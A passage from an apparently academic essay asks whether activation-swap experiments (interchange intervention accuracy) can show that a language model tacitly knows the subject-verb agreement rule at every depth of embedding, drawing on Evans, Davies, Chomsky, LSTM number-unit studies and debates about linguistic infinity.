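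To reduce the divergence, Grant and colleagues add a penalty to the search for an alignment. For each swap, they average natural states that have the values the swapped state should have, and penalise the swapped state's distance from this average. In the agreement example, the average would come from real plural sentences of the same depth as the base. On a language model, a small penalty reduced the divergence and left the IIA about the same. In an artificial task with ten classes, searching with the penalty alone reduced the divergence from 0.032 to 0.007, and the IIA was above 0.99 with either search.

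The penalty made a greater difference when Grant and colleagues searched for an alignment on one group of classes and tested it on another. Alignments found with the penalty had a higher IIA on the new classes, and the divergence in training accounted for 73 per cent of the variation in that IIA across the runs. A low score on unfamiliar lengths may therefore reflect a poor alignment rather than the absence of a common state. However, they tested this only on simple artificial data, and they note that less divergence does not guarantee that silent pathways stay silent.

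Measuring the distance from natural states doesn't identify the harmful cases either. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted pathways in four language models, using subject-verb agreement as one of their tasks. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, and Liu and Chen knew which successful interventions depended on them. Two common measures of distance at the intervention site identified these successes little better than guessing, and often worse. A much better test was to force later units back into the range they have in natural runs with the same output, and check how much of the decision disappeared. This test became unreliable on the larger models when each unit stayed within its usual range and only the combination of values was unusual.

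Experimenters could adapt the test to failed swaps. They would have to take the permitted ranges from all natural runs, because ranges taken only from runs that end in "are" might push the network toward "are". In the example with n and r, the last term is zero in all natural runs. Holding it at zero changes the score from −2 to 4, and the swap succeeds.

### Sentences that fit the template but not the rule

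A template can produce sentences in which the head-noun rule does not determine the correct verb. "The [noun] of the [noun]" gives "the colour of the keys", which takes "is", but also "the rest of the keys", which takes "are" although "rest" is singular. Linguists call nouns like "rest" and "majority" number-transparent, because the verb agrees with the noun after "of".

If 2 of 20 equally common head nouns are of this kind, at least one of them appears in the base or the source of 1 − 0.9² = 19% of pairs. If swaps with these nouns succeed half the time and all other swaps succeed, the IIA is 0.81 + 0.19 × 0.5 = 0.905, even though the network treats every genuine case of the rule correctly. As with "committee", the experimenter should remove these nouns before running any swaps.

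### A later step that fails

A site can hold the right grammatical number while a later part of the network fails to use it. In a transformer, the usual design for language models, attention moves information between tokens by giving each token a weighted average of information from the tokens available to it. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) includes a small transformer that chose the right verb more than 99 per cent of the time with zero to three attractors. In three of four training runs, blocking the single attention link from the subject to the verb in one layer reduced accuracy to about 50 per cent. The block did not change the subject's state in that layer's input, but the verb no longer had access to it.

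Sentence length alone can weaken the attention link between a head noun and its verb. Attention weights are proportional to the exponentials of scores and add up to 1. If the head noun's score is 3 higher than that of every other token, its weight is e³/(e³ + k), where k is the number of other tokens. With 4 other tokens the weight is 0.83, and with 100 it is 0.17. The head noun's state could be the same in both sentences, but much less of it would reach the verb in the longer one.

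One way to allow for the network's own errors is to rescale the score. *Scaling interpretability with LLMs* sets the network's accuracy on the task as the upper bound and the performance of a dummy classifier as the lower bound:

rescaled IIA = (IIA − dummy) ÷ (accuracy − dummy)

Rescaling can make the score too high. When depths 0 to 9 are equally likely, the agreement network that ignores its site beyond depth 2 has an IIA of 0.65. Its accuracy is also 0.65, and a dummy classifier would score 0.5, so the rescaled IIA is 1.00. The formula removes the penalty for every failure beyond depth 2 without any evidence about what caused the failure.

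### Competence and performance

Linguists have a well-known defence for failures of this kind. In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax*, Chomsky (1965) distinguished competence, a speaker's knowledge of the language, from performance, the use of that knowledge in actual situations. Linguistic theory describes an ideal speaker "unaffected by such grammatically irrelevant conditions as memory limitations", so a sentence can be grammatical even if nobody can follow it, like the earlier one about the guard, the dogs and the boy. Chomsky also argued that limiting how often speakers may apply a rule would not exclude such sentences, because different rules that each apply only once can also produce them. He therefore attributed the limit to performance and left the rules unchanged.

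George Miller and Chomsky's chapter *Finitary Models of Language Users* (1963) represents this division with a finite device. One component stores the rules of a grammar, while others hold the input temporarily, make a first guess and compare it with what the rules generate. The rules may cover sentences of every length, but the temporary store has a fixed size. Enlarging it would let the device handle longer sentences without changing the rules, much as pencil and paper let someone multiply large numbers without learning more arithmetic.

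By analogy, one could say that the agreement network knows the head-noun rule but has trouble applying it beyond depth 2. The obvious objection is that this defence can excuse any failure. Even a network that follows the nearest noun in long sentences would count as knowing the head-noun rule, if all its mistakes could be blamed on an unnamed limitation. Chomsky said that linguists must work out the rules from performance. If defenders may dismiss any performance that conflicts with the rule, then performance that fits the rule does not support it either.

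*(V)LMs generalize beyond surface co-occurrence* notes that people and language models both generally make more mistakes as the number of attractors rises. A defender can attribute this similarity to a shared performance limit, but it is equally consistent with the surface heuristics suggested by *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics*.

The defence can be tested once it specifies the limiting factor and includes predictions about it. If the limiting factor is weak attention, an experimenter can strengthen the link from the head noun to the verb in deep sentences without changing the site. The verb should then agree with the base's head noun when there is no swap and with the source's head noun when there is one, and the score at depth 3 should rise from 0.50 towards 1.00. Strengthening the link should not produce this result for a site that doesn't hold the number. If it does,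 the stronger link itself may be supplying the answer.

The limit should also cause failures on the inputs that its description picks out. According to *Memory Limits in Sentence Processing*, Ohio State University lecture notes on a parser with human-like memory demands, phrases such as "Kim's brother's friend's car" need only one partial structure in memory, however long they grow, and only centre-embedding requires several at once. A limit on the number of partial structures held in memory would explain failures on nested relative clauses, but not failures that begin when a speaker adds a third phrase like "near the door".

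Experimenters can separate candidate limits by varying one at a time. In *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025), the states of language models became harder to tell apart as the models tracked more entities. More entities also meant longer texts, so the experimenters padded the shorter texts to equal length. The models' behaviour still depended mainly on the number of entities, so length was not the main limit.

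Even a full recovery supports less than the defence suggests. It shows that the number is present in deep sentences and that the later layers could use it with help. Without help, the state still plays no part in the network's responses to those sentences. The state therefore doesn't meet Evans's criterion, though it would if the limit were absent.

### Approximate truth and a score of 0.9

Davies argued in 1989 that descriptions of neural networks in terms of tacit knowledge are only approximately true. A distributed network represents inputs of one kind by similar but not identical patterns, as in the "coffee" example, so the processes those patterns set off are also only similar. Saying that one state explains all the responses is therefore a useful simplification.

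IIA measures how often swaps produce the predicted verb, while Davies's point concerns how alike the causes are, so an IIA of 0.9 does not mean that the description is 90 per cent true. Two networks could both score 0.9 for different reasons. One has a slightly different state in every sentence, and swaps fail when "is" and "are" were already nearly tied. The other uses exactly the same state in 80 per cent of sentences and ignores it in the rest, where swaps succeed half the time (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9). Davies's description fits the first network. The second strictly satisfies his criterion for a narrower rule but fails it for the full one. An experimenter can tell the two apart by checking whether the failures occur mostly in near-ties or in particular kinds of sentence. A flawless network could also score 0.9 if the test sentences included a few nouns like "rest".

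A score of 1.00 would not refute Davies either, because the states could still differ by amounts too small to change the verb. Comparing the sizes of the effects, especially across depths, would be more informative than counting verbs. If the part of the state that carries number loses a tenth of its strength with each added phrase, 81 per cent remains at depth 2 but only 12 per cent at depth 20. "One state for every depth" would then be a good approximation only for short sentences.

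## Telling one cause from several by swapping between short and long sentences

A network could choose the right verb at every depth by using one state in short sentences and a different one in long sentences. By Evans's criterion, it would have tacit knowledge of two narrower rules and not of the rule that covers both, because no single state would help to explain all its responses. Swaps within each group can show that the short sentences share a state and that the long ones do too, but not that both groups share the same state. To rule out two separate states, an experimenter has to copy states from short sentences into long ones and vice versa.

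Many experiments on agreement don't swap states between short and long sentences. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, for example, uses pairs of sentences that differ only in the subject's grammatical number, so both have the same depth. This keeps the tokens aligned, but an experimenter who copies states only within such pairs can't tell whether a state from a short sentence works in a long one.

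### A score for each combination of depths

Let IIA(m, n) be the score for swaps in which the base has depth m and the source has depth n. The overall IIA is the average of these scores, weighted by the probability P(m, n) that the intervention distribution picks each combination:

IIA = Σ P(m, n) × IIA(m, n)

Suppose a network stores the head noun's number at site A in sentences of depth 0 to 2 and at site B in deeper sentences, and leaves the other site empty. The later layers read A if the base sentence has depth 2 or less and B if it is deeper, so the verb is always right in ordinary runs. An experimenter treats A and B as one site and always swaps them together. If either the base or the source has depth 2 or less and the other is deeper, the later layers read a site that was empty in the source, and the verb matches the prediction half the time.

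| Base depth | Source 0 | Source 1 | Source 2 | Source 3 | Source 4 | Source 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

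If base and source always have equal depth, the experimenter samples only the diagonal of this table and reports an IIA of 1.00. If the two depths are independent and 0 to 5 are equally likely, half of the swaps cross the boundary, and the IIA is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. If the depths are still independent but depth n has probability (1/2)^(n+1), a swap stays on one side of the boundary with probability 0.875² + 0.125² = 0.78, and the IIA is 0.78 + 0.22 × 0.5 = 0.89. A reader could easily mistake that score for evidence of a single noisy state. With independent depths, the IIA is 1 − q(1 − q), where q is the share of short sentences, so it never falls below 0.75.

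Separate scores by length also distinguish two sites from other faults. In the next table, "short" means depth 0 to 2.

| Network | Short base, short source | Short base, long source | Long base, short source | Long base, long source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One site at every depth | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Site A for short, site B for long | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| One site, which the later layers ignore in long sentences | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
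| One site, which stays empty in long sentences | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

Swaps between long sentences are enough to expose the networks in the last two rows, but exposing the network with two sites requires swaps between short and long sentences. A score near 0 on those mixed swaps would suggest a different arrangement, such as a single site where a positive value means plural in short sentences and singular in long ones. Low scores on mixed swaps can also come from copying the wrong token or creating a combination of states that no sentence produces, so the experimenter has to check for both before concluding that there are two sites.

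Filling in the table takes more swaps than estimating one average. By Hoeffding's inequality, 185 swaps are enough to estimate a single score to within 0.1 with 95 per cent confidence. To have the same confidence that all 36 scores are that accurate at once, we divide the 5 per cent chance of error among them. This requires 364 swaps per combination, or 13,104 in total, which is still a small experiment.

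The swapped site must also be narrow. The later layers of the two-site network need some signal of the base's depth to select A or B. If the experimenter copies the whole layer, the source's depth signal is copied too, so the later layers read whichever site the source filled and all 36 scores rise to 1.00. The whole-state swaps in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* therefore can't rule out separate sites.

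### Short-range and long-range number units

An LSTM, an older kind of language model that reads one word at a time and keeps information in memory cells, had something like this division. In *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019) switched off each of the 1,300 units in an English LSTM, one at a time. Switching off one unit cut accuracy on sentences like "the boys near the car greet the guy" from 92 to 48 per cent. Switching off another cut accuracy on sentences with a singular subject followed by a plural noun from 87 to 54 per cent. No other unit had a comparable effect.

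In sentences like "the boy greets the guy", switching off either unit made little difference, because other units also carried the subject's grammatical number. Lakretz and colleagues identified ten of these short-range units. They hold the number of the most recent noun, so they are reliable only if no other noun comes between subject and verb.

Lakretz and colleagues also trained classifiers to predict the subject's number from the network's activity at the subject, then tested them at later words in sentences whose second noun had the opposite number. A classifier using either of the two long-range units remained reliable throughout, but one using the rest of the network gave reversed answers by the second noun, because the same pattern of activity now represented that noun's number.

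This does not quite amount to two causes with separate domains. The long-range units presumably store the number in short sentences too, since nothing at the subject indicates whether another noun will follow. So they may help cause every response, with the short-range units as a backup in easy sentences. Switching a unit off tests whether a response depends on it, and a real cause can fail that test if it has a backup. Swapping only the long-range units might give a lower score in short sentences than in long ones, because the short-range units would still carry the base's number.

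Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues (2020), in *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans*, found similar long-range units in networks trained on Italian. They compared an existing network with 19 others they trained from different random starting weights. When a plural subject was followed by a singular noun, switching off two units was enough on average to reduce accuracy to chance.

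They reasoned that with so few units, the network could carry only one number at a time over a distance. They tested this on Italian sentences such as "The son that the girl next to the fathers loves avoids...", in which the girl loves the son and the son avoids someone. The network has to keep the son's number until "avoids" while also carrying the girl's number past "fathers" to "loves". It did better than chance on the outer verb ("avoids"), but it got the inner verb ("loves") wrong more often than right when the two subjects differed in number. When the inner verb directly followed its subject, as in "the son that the boy observes avoids", the network still made many mistakes but did better than chance, probably because of the short-range units. It made almost no errors when one dependency ended before the next began.

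The 61 Italian students in a parallel experiment also found the inner verb harder, but stayed above chance. Lakretz and colleagues mention related work in which networks trained on artificial sentences with up to five levels of nesting failed at greater depths.

These results are a reason to divide the test sentences in more than one way. A table that counts only prepositional phrases would miss a difference between inner and outer verbs. An experimenter could test for this difference by copying the number state, in both directions, between a sentence about to continue with an outer verb and one about to continue with an inner verb.

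Early transformers had the same difficulty. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026) describes a 2022 experiment in which these models were almost perfect when the inner subject stood next to its verb, and below chance when a prepositional phrase separated the two. Newer models may do much better, but we could not tell from accuracy alone whether they use one state for all these verbs or several.

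### Looking for the groups in the results

Both tables require the experimenter to guess what divides the domain. The bucketing method of Li and colleagues instead finds the groups from the swap results. It builds a graph in which each point is an input that the network answers correctly, and a line connects two inputs if the swaps between them succeed in both directions. If one state served all the inputs in the same way, every point would connect to every other.

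A clique is a set of points that are all connected to each other. Finding the largest clique in a big graph can take far too long, and a few chance failures would stop a good group from qualifying, so Li and colleagues accept quasi-cliques, groups with at least 98 per cent of the possible connections. Their search starts from each of the ten best-connected inputs, adds others one at a time while the group still meets that threshold, and keeps the largest group. It then removes that group and searches again.

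In the logic task, where the network evaluates "(A and B) or C", the two groups differed in whether "A and B" was true. This split resembles the one in the two-site network, but here the experimenters used only one site. The hypothesis lacked a variable for "A and B". When Li and colleagues added one, they found a nearly perfect site for it at a later token and a partial one at an earlier token. The inputs at the partial site again fell into two groups, and A was always false in the larger one. They concluded that the network first computes "A and B" and then combines the result with C. The network could instead have computed "(A or C) and (B or C)", which always gives the same answer.

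In the second task, Gemma-2-2B-Instruct, a small open model from Google, read ten statements such as "John fills a cup with beer" and answered a question about one of them. The hypothesis was that a state at the end of the prompt holds the position of the relevant statement. Li and colleagues used 512 prompts, which make 130,816 pairs, and only 24 per cent of the pairs were connected. The dense group consisted mainly of questions about the first three statements and the last one, and most questions about the six in between fell outside it. *Mixing Mechanisms* had found the same pattern by comparing scores for each position. When Li and colleagues sorted new prompts, the IIA within the good group was 90 per cent using position alone and 98 per cent using a classifier on features of the network's internal activity. These results are evidence that the state fails to carry the position for the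 middle statements, but not that another single state carries it instead, because the prompts outside the dense group did not form a second one.

In the third task, Li and colleagues searched Llama-3.1-8B for a site that holds the language spoken in a city but not other facts about the city, such as its time zone. The IIA on new pairs was only 14.3 per cent, and about 10 per cent of pairs were connected. The method found one dense group of English-speaking cities and another of Spanish-speaking ones, each with an IIA of about 98 per cent. Li and colleagues take this to mean that the site preserves some coarse information about language.

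The groups are weak evidence for that. If the base and source are both English-speaking cities, the swap is predicted to leave the network's answer unchanged. A site with no influence on the answer would therefore connect every pair of cities with the same language and no others. In the agreement task, it would produce one perfect group of singular sentences and another of plural ones. A dense group is informative only if it includes many contrast pairs, as the groups of short and long sentences in the two-site network do.

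The threshold of 0.98 can also hide a rare group. In the two-site network, a swap between a short and a long sentence succeeds half the time, so both directions succeed for about a quarter of these pairs. If a share x of a group consists of long sentences, about 1.5x(1 − x) of its lines are missing. This stays under the 2 per cent that the threshold allows when x is below about 1.35 per cent. Suppose depth n has probability (1/2)^(n+1) and the network uses site B only from depth 7. Such sentences make up 0.8 per cent of the sample, so the search could put all the sentences in one group. Sampling rare depths more often would prevent this.

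### When two states count as one

A defender of the single rule might say that the two-site network does have one state, that of having "plural" at A or at B. This disjunctive state occurs in every sentence with a plural head noun, and the verb depends on it.

If we accept such states without restriction, Davies's criterion no longer excludes anything. His lookup machine List has 25 entries for strings that begin with b, so whenever it pronounces such a string, it is in the state of using one of those 25 entries. List would then tacitly know the rule for b, and the distinction between List and Syst would disappear.

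Two physical parts can work as one cause. Let a and b be activations at sites A and B, with +1 for plural, −1 for singular and 0 for empty. One network chooses the verb by the sign of a in short sentences and the sign of b in long ones. Another always uses the sign of a + b. In ordinary runs, the two networks give the same verbs. If we copy a = 1 and b = 0 from a short plural sentence into a long one, the first network uses b = 0 and chooses at random, while the second uses a + b = 1 and chooses the plural. The second network's choice doesn't depend on which site the value came from, so the sum is a single state for the purposes of Evans's criterion.

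The same reasoning applies to the two long-range units in the English LSTM, one for singular subjects and one for plural subjects. In the Italian network that Lakretz and colleagues examined most closely, the most important unit handled both, taking positive values for plural and negative values for singular. It would be odd if the Italian network could know the rule and the English one could not, just because training happened to produce two units in the English one. Both English units affect the choice of verb through fixed weights in every sentence, so together they resemble the sum a + b. Swapping the pair between sentences would test this.

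It can be harder to count the states when they change gradually with depth. Suppose the network represents the number as an arrow in a plane, which turns by 15 degrees with each added phrase, and the later layers measure it along the direction for the base's depth. A copied arrow then has an effect proportional to cos(15° × (n − m)). Swaps succeed when the depths differ by up to 5, are at chance when they differ by 6, and produce the wrong verb when they differ by 7 to 17. The table for depths 0 to 5 would contain only 1.00s. Over a wider range, nearby depths are interchangeable and distant ones aren't, with no boundary between one state and the next. Reporting how far apart two depths can be before swaps fail is then more informative than reporting a number of causes.

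### Shared causes before and after the two sites

Sites A and B might both get their information from the same earlier state, for example the activations at the word "keys" in the first layer. This state helps cause the verb at every depth, and copying it between head nouns would give a high score everywhere. If any shared cause is enough, the two-site network satisfies Evans's criterion after all.

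But List has shared causes too. All its pronunciations of strings that begin with b depend on its detecting that letter. Copying the first-layer activations of "keys" is almost the same as replacing the word in the input, so any network that gets the verb right will respond correctly to the swap.

Whether a shared state is a single cause for the rule depends on which step of the rule it carries out. The head-noun rule requires the network to find the head noun and then make the verb agree with it. In "the keys on the table", the first layer represents "keys" as plural and "table" as singular, but probably does not yet represent which is the head. The early state is therefore a single cause for the number of a particular noun. If the network then finds the head by one mechanism in short sentences and another in long ones, it has no single cause for the number of the head noun.

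A shared state can also come after the two sites. Suppose A and B both feed a site C just before the verb. Copying C will succeed at every depth, but it would also succeed if C held only the chosen verb. Li and colleagues likewise found a nearly perfect site for the final answer of their logic task at the last token, where the network gives its output. C is a better candidate if it holds the number separately from the choice of verb, for instance if copying it changes "was" to "were" in one sentence and "is" to "are" in another. A and B would then be two routes to the same state, and such a network could have tacit knowledge of the agreement rule even though swaps between short and long sentences fail at A and B.

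A low score on swaps between short and long sentences counts against a single state at the tested site, but the experimenter needs to test other layers before drawing a conclusion about the network. The most useful sites are those where the network has identified the head noun but not yet chosen a verb.

### Lasting mechanisms and momentary activations

Evans's speaker knows what *a* stands for even when asleep, so the state that explains this knowledge has to last. An activation exists only during one run. The activations that stand for "plural" in two different sentences are separate events, however similar they are. In a passage Budding quotes, Davies asks for a "component mechanism or processor" that mediates the different responses, which also suggests something that lasts.

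In a neural network, the weights, not the activations, persist from one input to the next. An argument that infers tacit knowledge from swaps therefore also needs the premise that if activations at a site are interchangeable throughout the domain, the same weights produce and use them throughout the domain.

This premise also explains why an experimenter may copy the state at the head noun from token 2 of one sentence to token 5 of another. A transformer applies the same weights at every position, so the same parts of the network can write and read the noun's number in both sentences. Sites A and B are different because different weights read them.

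The premise can be false. A heating system could have two thermometers, one for mild days and one for cold days, that both send readings in degrees Celsius to the same control unit. If someone copied a reading from a cold day to a mild one, the control unit would respond correctly, although the readings come from different instruments. Similarly, a network could use one mechanism to determine the head noun's number in short sentences and another in long ones. If both mechanisms stored the number in the same format at the same site, all swaps would succeed.

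The small transformer in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* shows why the two questions need separate tests. A classifier could read the subject's number from its activations with at least 99 per cent accuracy, both on sentences like those in its training and on different ones, which suggests a common format. But in one of the four training runs, blocking the attention link from subject to verb in the second layer destroyed the network's accuracy only when the first layer was blocked too, because some of the information also travelled through attention there. The two routes can count as parts of one mechanism if they work together in every sentence, but the network has two mechanisms if one route serves short sentences and the other long ones. An experimenter could test this by blocking each route separately and comparing how much accuracy falls at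 each depth.

Another test applies Davies's idea of revision to the weights. The experimenter could reverse the sign of the weights that read the number, so that the network treats plural as singular. If the network has one reading mechanism, the verbs should change at every depth. In the two-site network, reversing the sign of the weights that read A would change only the verbs in sentences of depth 0 to 2. The mechanism that writes the number needs a similar test. Together with swaps between lengths, these tests would provide evidence about the lasting mechanism as well as the format of the activations.

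### Schröder's objection about look-up tables

The philosopher Jürgen Schröder objected in 1998 that Davies's criterion counterintuitively groups distributed networks with look-up tables. The two do seem very different, since changing one weight in a distributed network can affect its responses to many inputs, unlike damaging one entry in List. A distributed network may also respond correctly to new inputs, for which List has no entry.

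Schröder proposed a modified definition of causal systematicity to avoid this result. He connected it with the idea that several dispositions can share a categorical base, meaning an underlying physical structure. For example, the free electrons in copper explain why it conducts both electricity and heat. Similarly, one set of weights could underlie a network's dispositions to choose the right verb in many sentences, even if the activations for those sentences have no identical part. Budding's weaker condition on the inputs has a similar effect.

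A shared base is a good reason to distinguish distributed networks from List, but it doesn't establish knowledge of a particular rule. The two-site network also has a shared base, since one set of weights underlies its responses to both short and long sentences. We would still need to know whether the same part of that base is used at every depth. Swapping states between short and long sentences helps to answer this without requiring identical activations, because a copied state only has to be similar enough to produce the predicted verb.

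Schröder also thought that a single implicit rule might be psychologically real without having causal effects. Someone who accepts this could attribute the agreement rule to the two-site network on other grounds, such as that it produces correct verbs at every depth. But that would not answer Quine's question about what makes one set of rules the right one, which Evans and Davies tried to answer by appealing to causes.

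## Finite evidence and rules without an upper bound

Swaps between short and long sentences can show that one state serves every depth in a test set. The head-noun rule also covers deeper sentences, and an argument with four premises concludes that no test result can settle what happens in them:

1. A network tacitly knows a rule only if one state helps to explain its responses to every input in the rule's domain.
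2. The domain of a recursive rule has no longest input.
3. Every test set has a longest input.
4. For any length, there is a bounded rival that passes every test up to that length.

A bounded rival is a hypothesis that agrees with the recursive rule up to some depth and differs from it at greater depths. Each added phrase makes a sentence longer, so a limit on length is also a limit on depth. Suppose a network has passed every test down to depth 40. By premise 4, we would have seen the same results if the network used its state only down to depth 40. By premise 2, there are deeper sentences, and by premise 1, a network with that limit doesn't know the rule. So the results don't entail that the tested network knows the rule.

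### How to build a bounded rival

Premise 4 may sound like a bare logical possibility, but such networks are easy to construct. Take a network that chooses the verb by the sign of a number n at one site, with plural positive and singular negative, and suppose n always lies between −10 and 10. Add a unit that counts the phrases in the subject, r, and let the later layers compute

"are" minus "is" = n − 100 × max(0, r − 40)

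The added term is zero down to depth 40, so up to that depth the modified network produces the same verbs as the original, with or without a swap. The two networks therefore have the same IIA under any intervention distribution that stays within these depths. From depth 41 on, the verb is always "is", so the site has no influence on it, though the site may still hold the right number.

The same recipe works for any finite list of test inputs, whether or not they have depth in common. One can number the inputs and add a unit that stays at zero for them and becomes active for all others.

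Nested brackets are a less contrived example. A string such as "([])" is balanced if every closing bracket matches the most recent unmatched opening bracket. A machine can predict the closing brackets by keeping a list called a stack. It adds each opening bracket to the end of the list and removes the last one when that bracket closes. The unlimited machine can store any number of brackets, while the limited machine can store only m and drops the oldest when a new one doesn't fit.

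With m = 2, both machines handle "([])". After "([{", the unlimited machine holds all three brackets, but the rival holds only "[" and "{". Both predict "}" and then "]", but the rival then has no record of the "(" and so no basis for predicting ")". On strings whose depth never exceeds 2, the two stacks always have the same contents, so no swap between such strings can distinguish the machines.

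### Why no average covers every depth

An intervention distribution can include all depths, but it can't weight them equally, because equal probabilities would add up to infinity or to 0 instead of 1.

No choice of unequal weights rules out every bounded rival. Let D be the greater of the two depths in a swap, and let pₙ be the probability that D = n.

- The probabilities add up to 1, so p₀ + p₁ + … + p_L comes as close to 1 as we like if L is large enough.
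- For any ε above 0, we can therefore choose an L for which this sum exceeds 1 − ε.
- A network that passes every swap with D ≤ L and fails all the others has an IIA equal to this sum, which is above 1 − ε.

If depth n has probability (1/2)^(n+1) and the two depths are independent, a network that fails every swap involving a depth greater than 10 still scores above 0.999. Giving more weight to deep sentences raises this limit but doesn't remove it. If depth n instead has probability 1/((n+1)(n+2)), a score above 0.999 requires success down to depth 1,998, but the network can still fail at every greater depth.

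An experimenter who knew L could choose a distribution that exposes the failure. But L is unknown, and for every distribution there is some L for which the failure would almost never show up.

One could also weight depths 1 to N equally and ask what the score approaches as N grows. This would expose a network that fails at every depth beyond L, because those depths eventually make up nearly all of the test, but not one that fails whenever the depth of the base is a prime number. Such a network scores 0.75 over depths 1 to 100 and 0.92 over depths 1 to a million, and its score approaches 1.00 even though it fails at infinitely many depths. Berg (2025), in *Problems for 'standard' dispositionalist accounts of semantic content*, uses prime numbers in the same way against a theory of meaning that ignores a speaker's deviant answers if their share approaches zero. The share does approach zero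 if the speaker deviates only at prime-numbered attempts.

Scores by depth don't close the gap between finite evidence and an unbounded rule either, but they show the depth at which the evidence stops. If the score is reported as "at least 0.95 at each depth from 0 to 40", a lower score at depth 30 alone can refute the claim, provided the sample at that depth is large enough. The claim doesn't cover depth 41. An average of 0.999 over an unbounded distribution appears to cover depth 41, but may include no swaps at that depth. Experimenters should therefore report the greatest depth they tested and the number of swaps at each depth. Otherwise, readers can't tell whether a network succeeded at depth 40 or was never tested there.

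### Whether the domain has a longest sentence

Premise 2 is part of a long dispute in linguistics. Pullum (2012), in *Applying Logic*, collects statements by linguists who hold that no human language consists of a finite set of sentences. The usual argument resembles a proof by mathematical induction. "Very nice" is grammatical in English, and any grammatical expression of this kind remains grammatical with one more "very" in front, so English has infinitely many grammatical expressions.

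In 2010, Geoffrey Pullum and Barbara Scholz objected that the second step of this reasoning assumes what the argument should prove. Anyone who thought that there was a longest expression would deny that we can always add another "very", and the judgements of actual speakers concern only short expressions. *Recursion, Infinity, and Modeling* (2010) points out that, in the wider debate, some linguists infer that language is infinite because it has recursive rules, while others infer that it has recursive rules because it is infinite, and that using both arguments together would be circular. The chapter concludes that infinity is a choice linguists make when they model a language.

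*Pullum's philosophy of linguistics towards a unified framework* says that Pullum and Scholz gave only the first half of the critique, and looks towards a philosophy of linguistics that might itself be finitist. Kornai (2014), in *Resolving the infinitude controversy*, accepts the inductive argument for languages in general but describes exceptions, such as Dyirbal and Pirahã, that appear to lack recursive devices. He argues that these languages function no less well than others.

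Pullum prefers grammars that state conditions on expressions instead of generating them. For example, "A present-tense verb agrees with the head of its subject" states a condition and leaves open how long subjects can be. If the longest English subject had a million words, the condition would still cover it, but no test set would include subjects nearly that long. The argument about tacit knowledge therefore needs only the weaker premise that the domain extends beyond any test people will actually run.

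Some neural networks give a more definite reason to doubt premise 2. Many language models have a context window, the largest number of tokens they can process at once. For GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, the limit is 1,024. "The key" takes two tokens and each phrase such as "near the door" takes three, so GPT-2 can process subjects no deeper than 340.

This limit makes it possible to test every depth. There are 341 × 341 = 116,281 combinations of base depth and source depth. To estimate all of their scores to within 0.1, with 95 per cent confidence in the whole table, Hoeffding's inequality requires 768 swaps for each combination, or about 89 million in total. That experiment would be large but possible for such a small model. If every score were near 1.00, the results would rule out every rival that fails at all depths beyond some limit within the window.

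Finite tests would not rule out other rivals. With ten nouns and one preposition there are 10³⁴¹ subjects at depth 340, and a network could go wrong only when one particular sequence of nouns occurs. Finite results therefore cannot entail that a network follows a rule over any domain too large to test completely, even a finite one. Evans's hundred sentences avoid this problem because an experimenter can run them all, but GPT-2's domain is too large for that.

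The window creates another difficulty, because Premise 1 concerns a network's responses to every input in the domain, and GPT-2 has no response to a subject of depth 341. Either the head-noun rule that GPT-2 could know covers only sentences that fit in the window, or the criterion has to include responses that the network would give if it could process the sentence. The second reading needs an account of what makes it true that a network would give one verb and not the other.

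### Reading the weights

Tests are not the only source of evidence about a network. Experimenters also have its weights, and a calculation from the weights can cover inputs that nobody has run. Suppose the verb depends on a weighted average over the tokens of the subject, in which a plural noun counts as +1, a singular noun as −1 and any other word as 0. As in the earlier example of weak attention, the head noun's score is 3 higher than that of every other token. If the subject has k other tokens, a of which are nouns of the opposite number and the rest are not nouns, the average is

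h × (e³ − a) ÷ (e³ + k)

where h is the head noun's own value, +1 or −1. The verb agrees with the head noun as long as a is below e³, which is about 20.09. The network is therefore right with up to 20 attractors and wrong with 21. A test with zero to three attractors would give it a perfect score, while the formula predicts the failure without a single run.

The same kind of calculation can support an unlimited rule. If an earlier layer had set the value of every noun except the head to zero, the average would be h × e³ ÷ (e³ + k). This shrinks as the subject grows but never changes sign, so in exact arithmetic the verb would be right at every depth. Inspecting the weights would also expose the deliberately built rival, because they include a unit that computes max(0, r − 40).

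None of this makes premise 3 false, since a proof from the weights is not a test result. But the argument doesn't rule out using such a proof to learn about untested depths. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026), a mathematical paper on interpretation, also notes that in practice one may be able to verify an abstraction only on some or all of the inputs that arise from the low-level model itself, and it defines a separate relation for interchange interventions.

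It is less clear how far proofs can reach in real networks. *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (2023) studies transformers trained on brackets with a maximum depth. It calls methods myopic if they examine single parts of a network, such as one weight matrix or attention pattern. The paper proves that pruning a larger random transformer can approximate any given transformer, so a single component may reveal little about what the whole network computes. It also shows that uniform attention, which gives all tokens the same weight, can be enough to perform well on these languages. A researcher looking for attention on the matching bracket might not find it, even in a network that works. A proof about every depth therefore has to follow the computation through the whole network, which is manageable in the example with one average but very hard in a model with billions of weights.

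### Ordinary induction and Kripke's quus

Someone may accept all four premises and reply that finite evidence doesn't entail any general claim in science. No finite set of measurements entails that all copper conducts electricity, yet we know that it does. If knowledge required entailment, the argument would rule out general knowledge in physics as well as in the study of neural networks.

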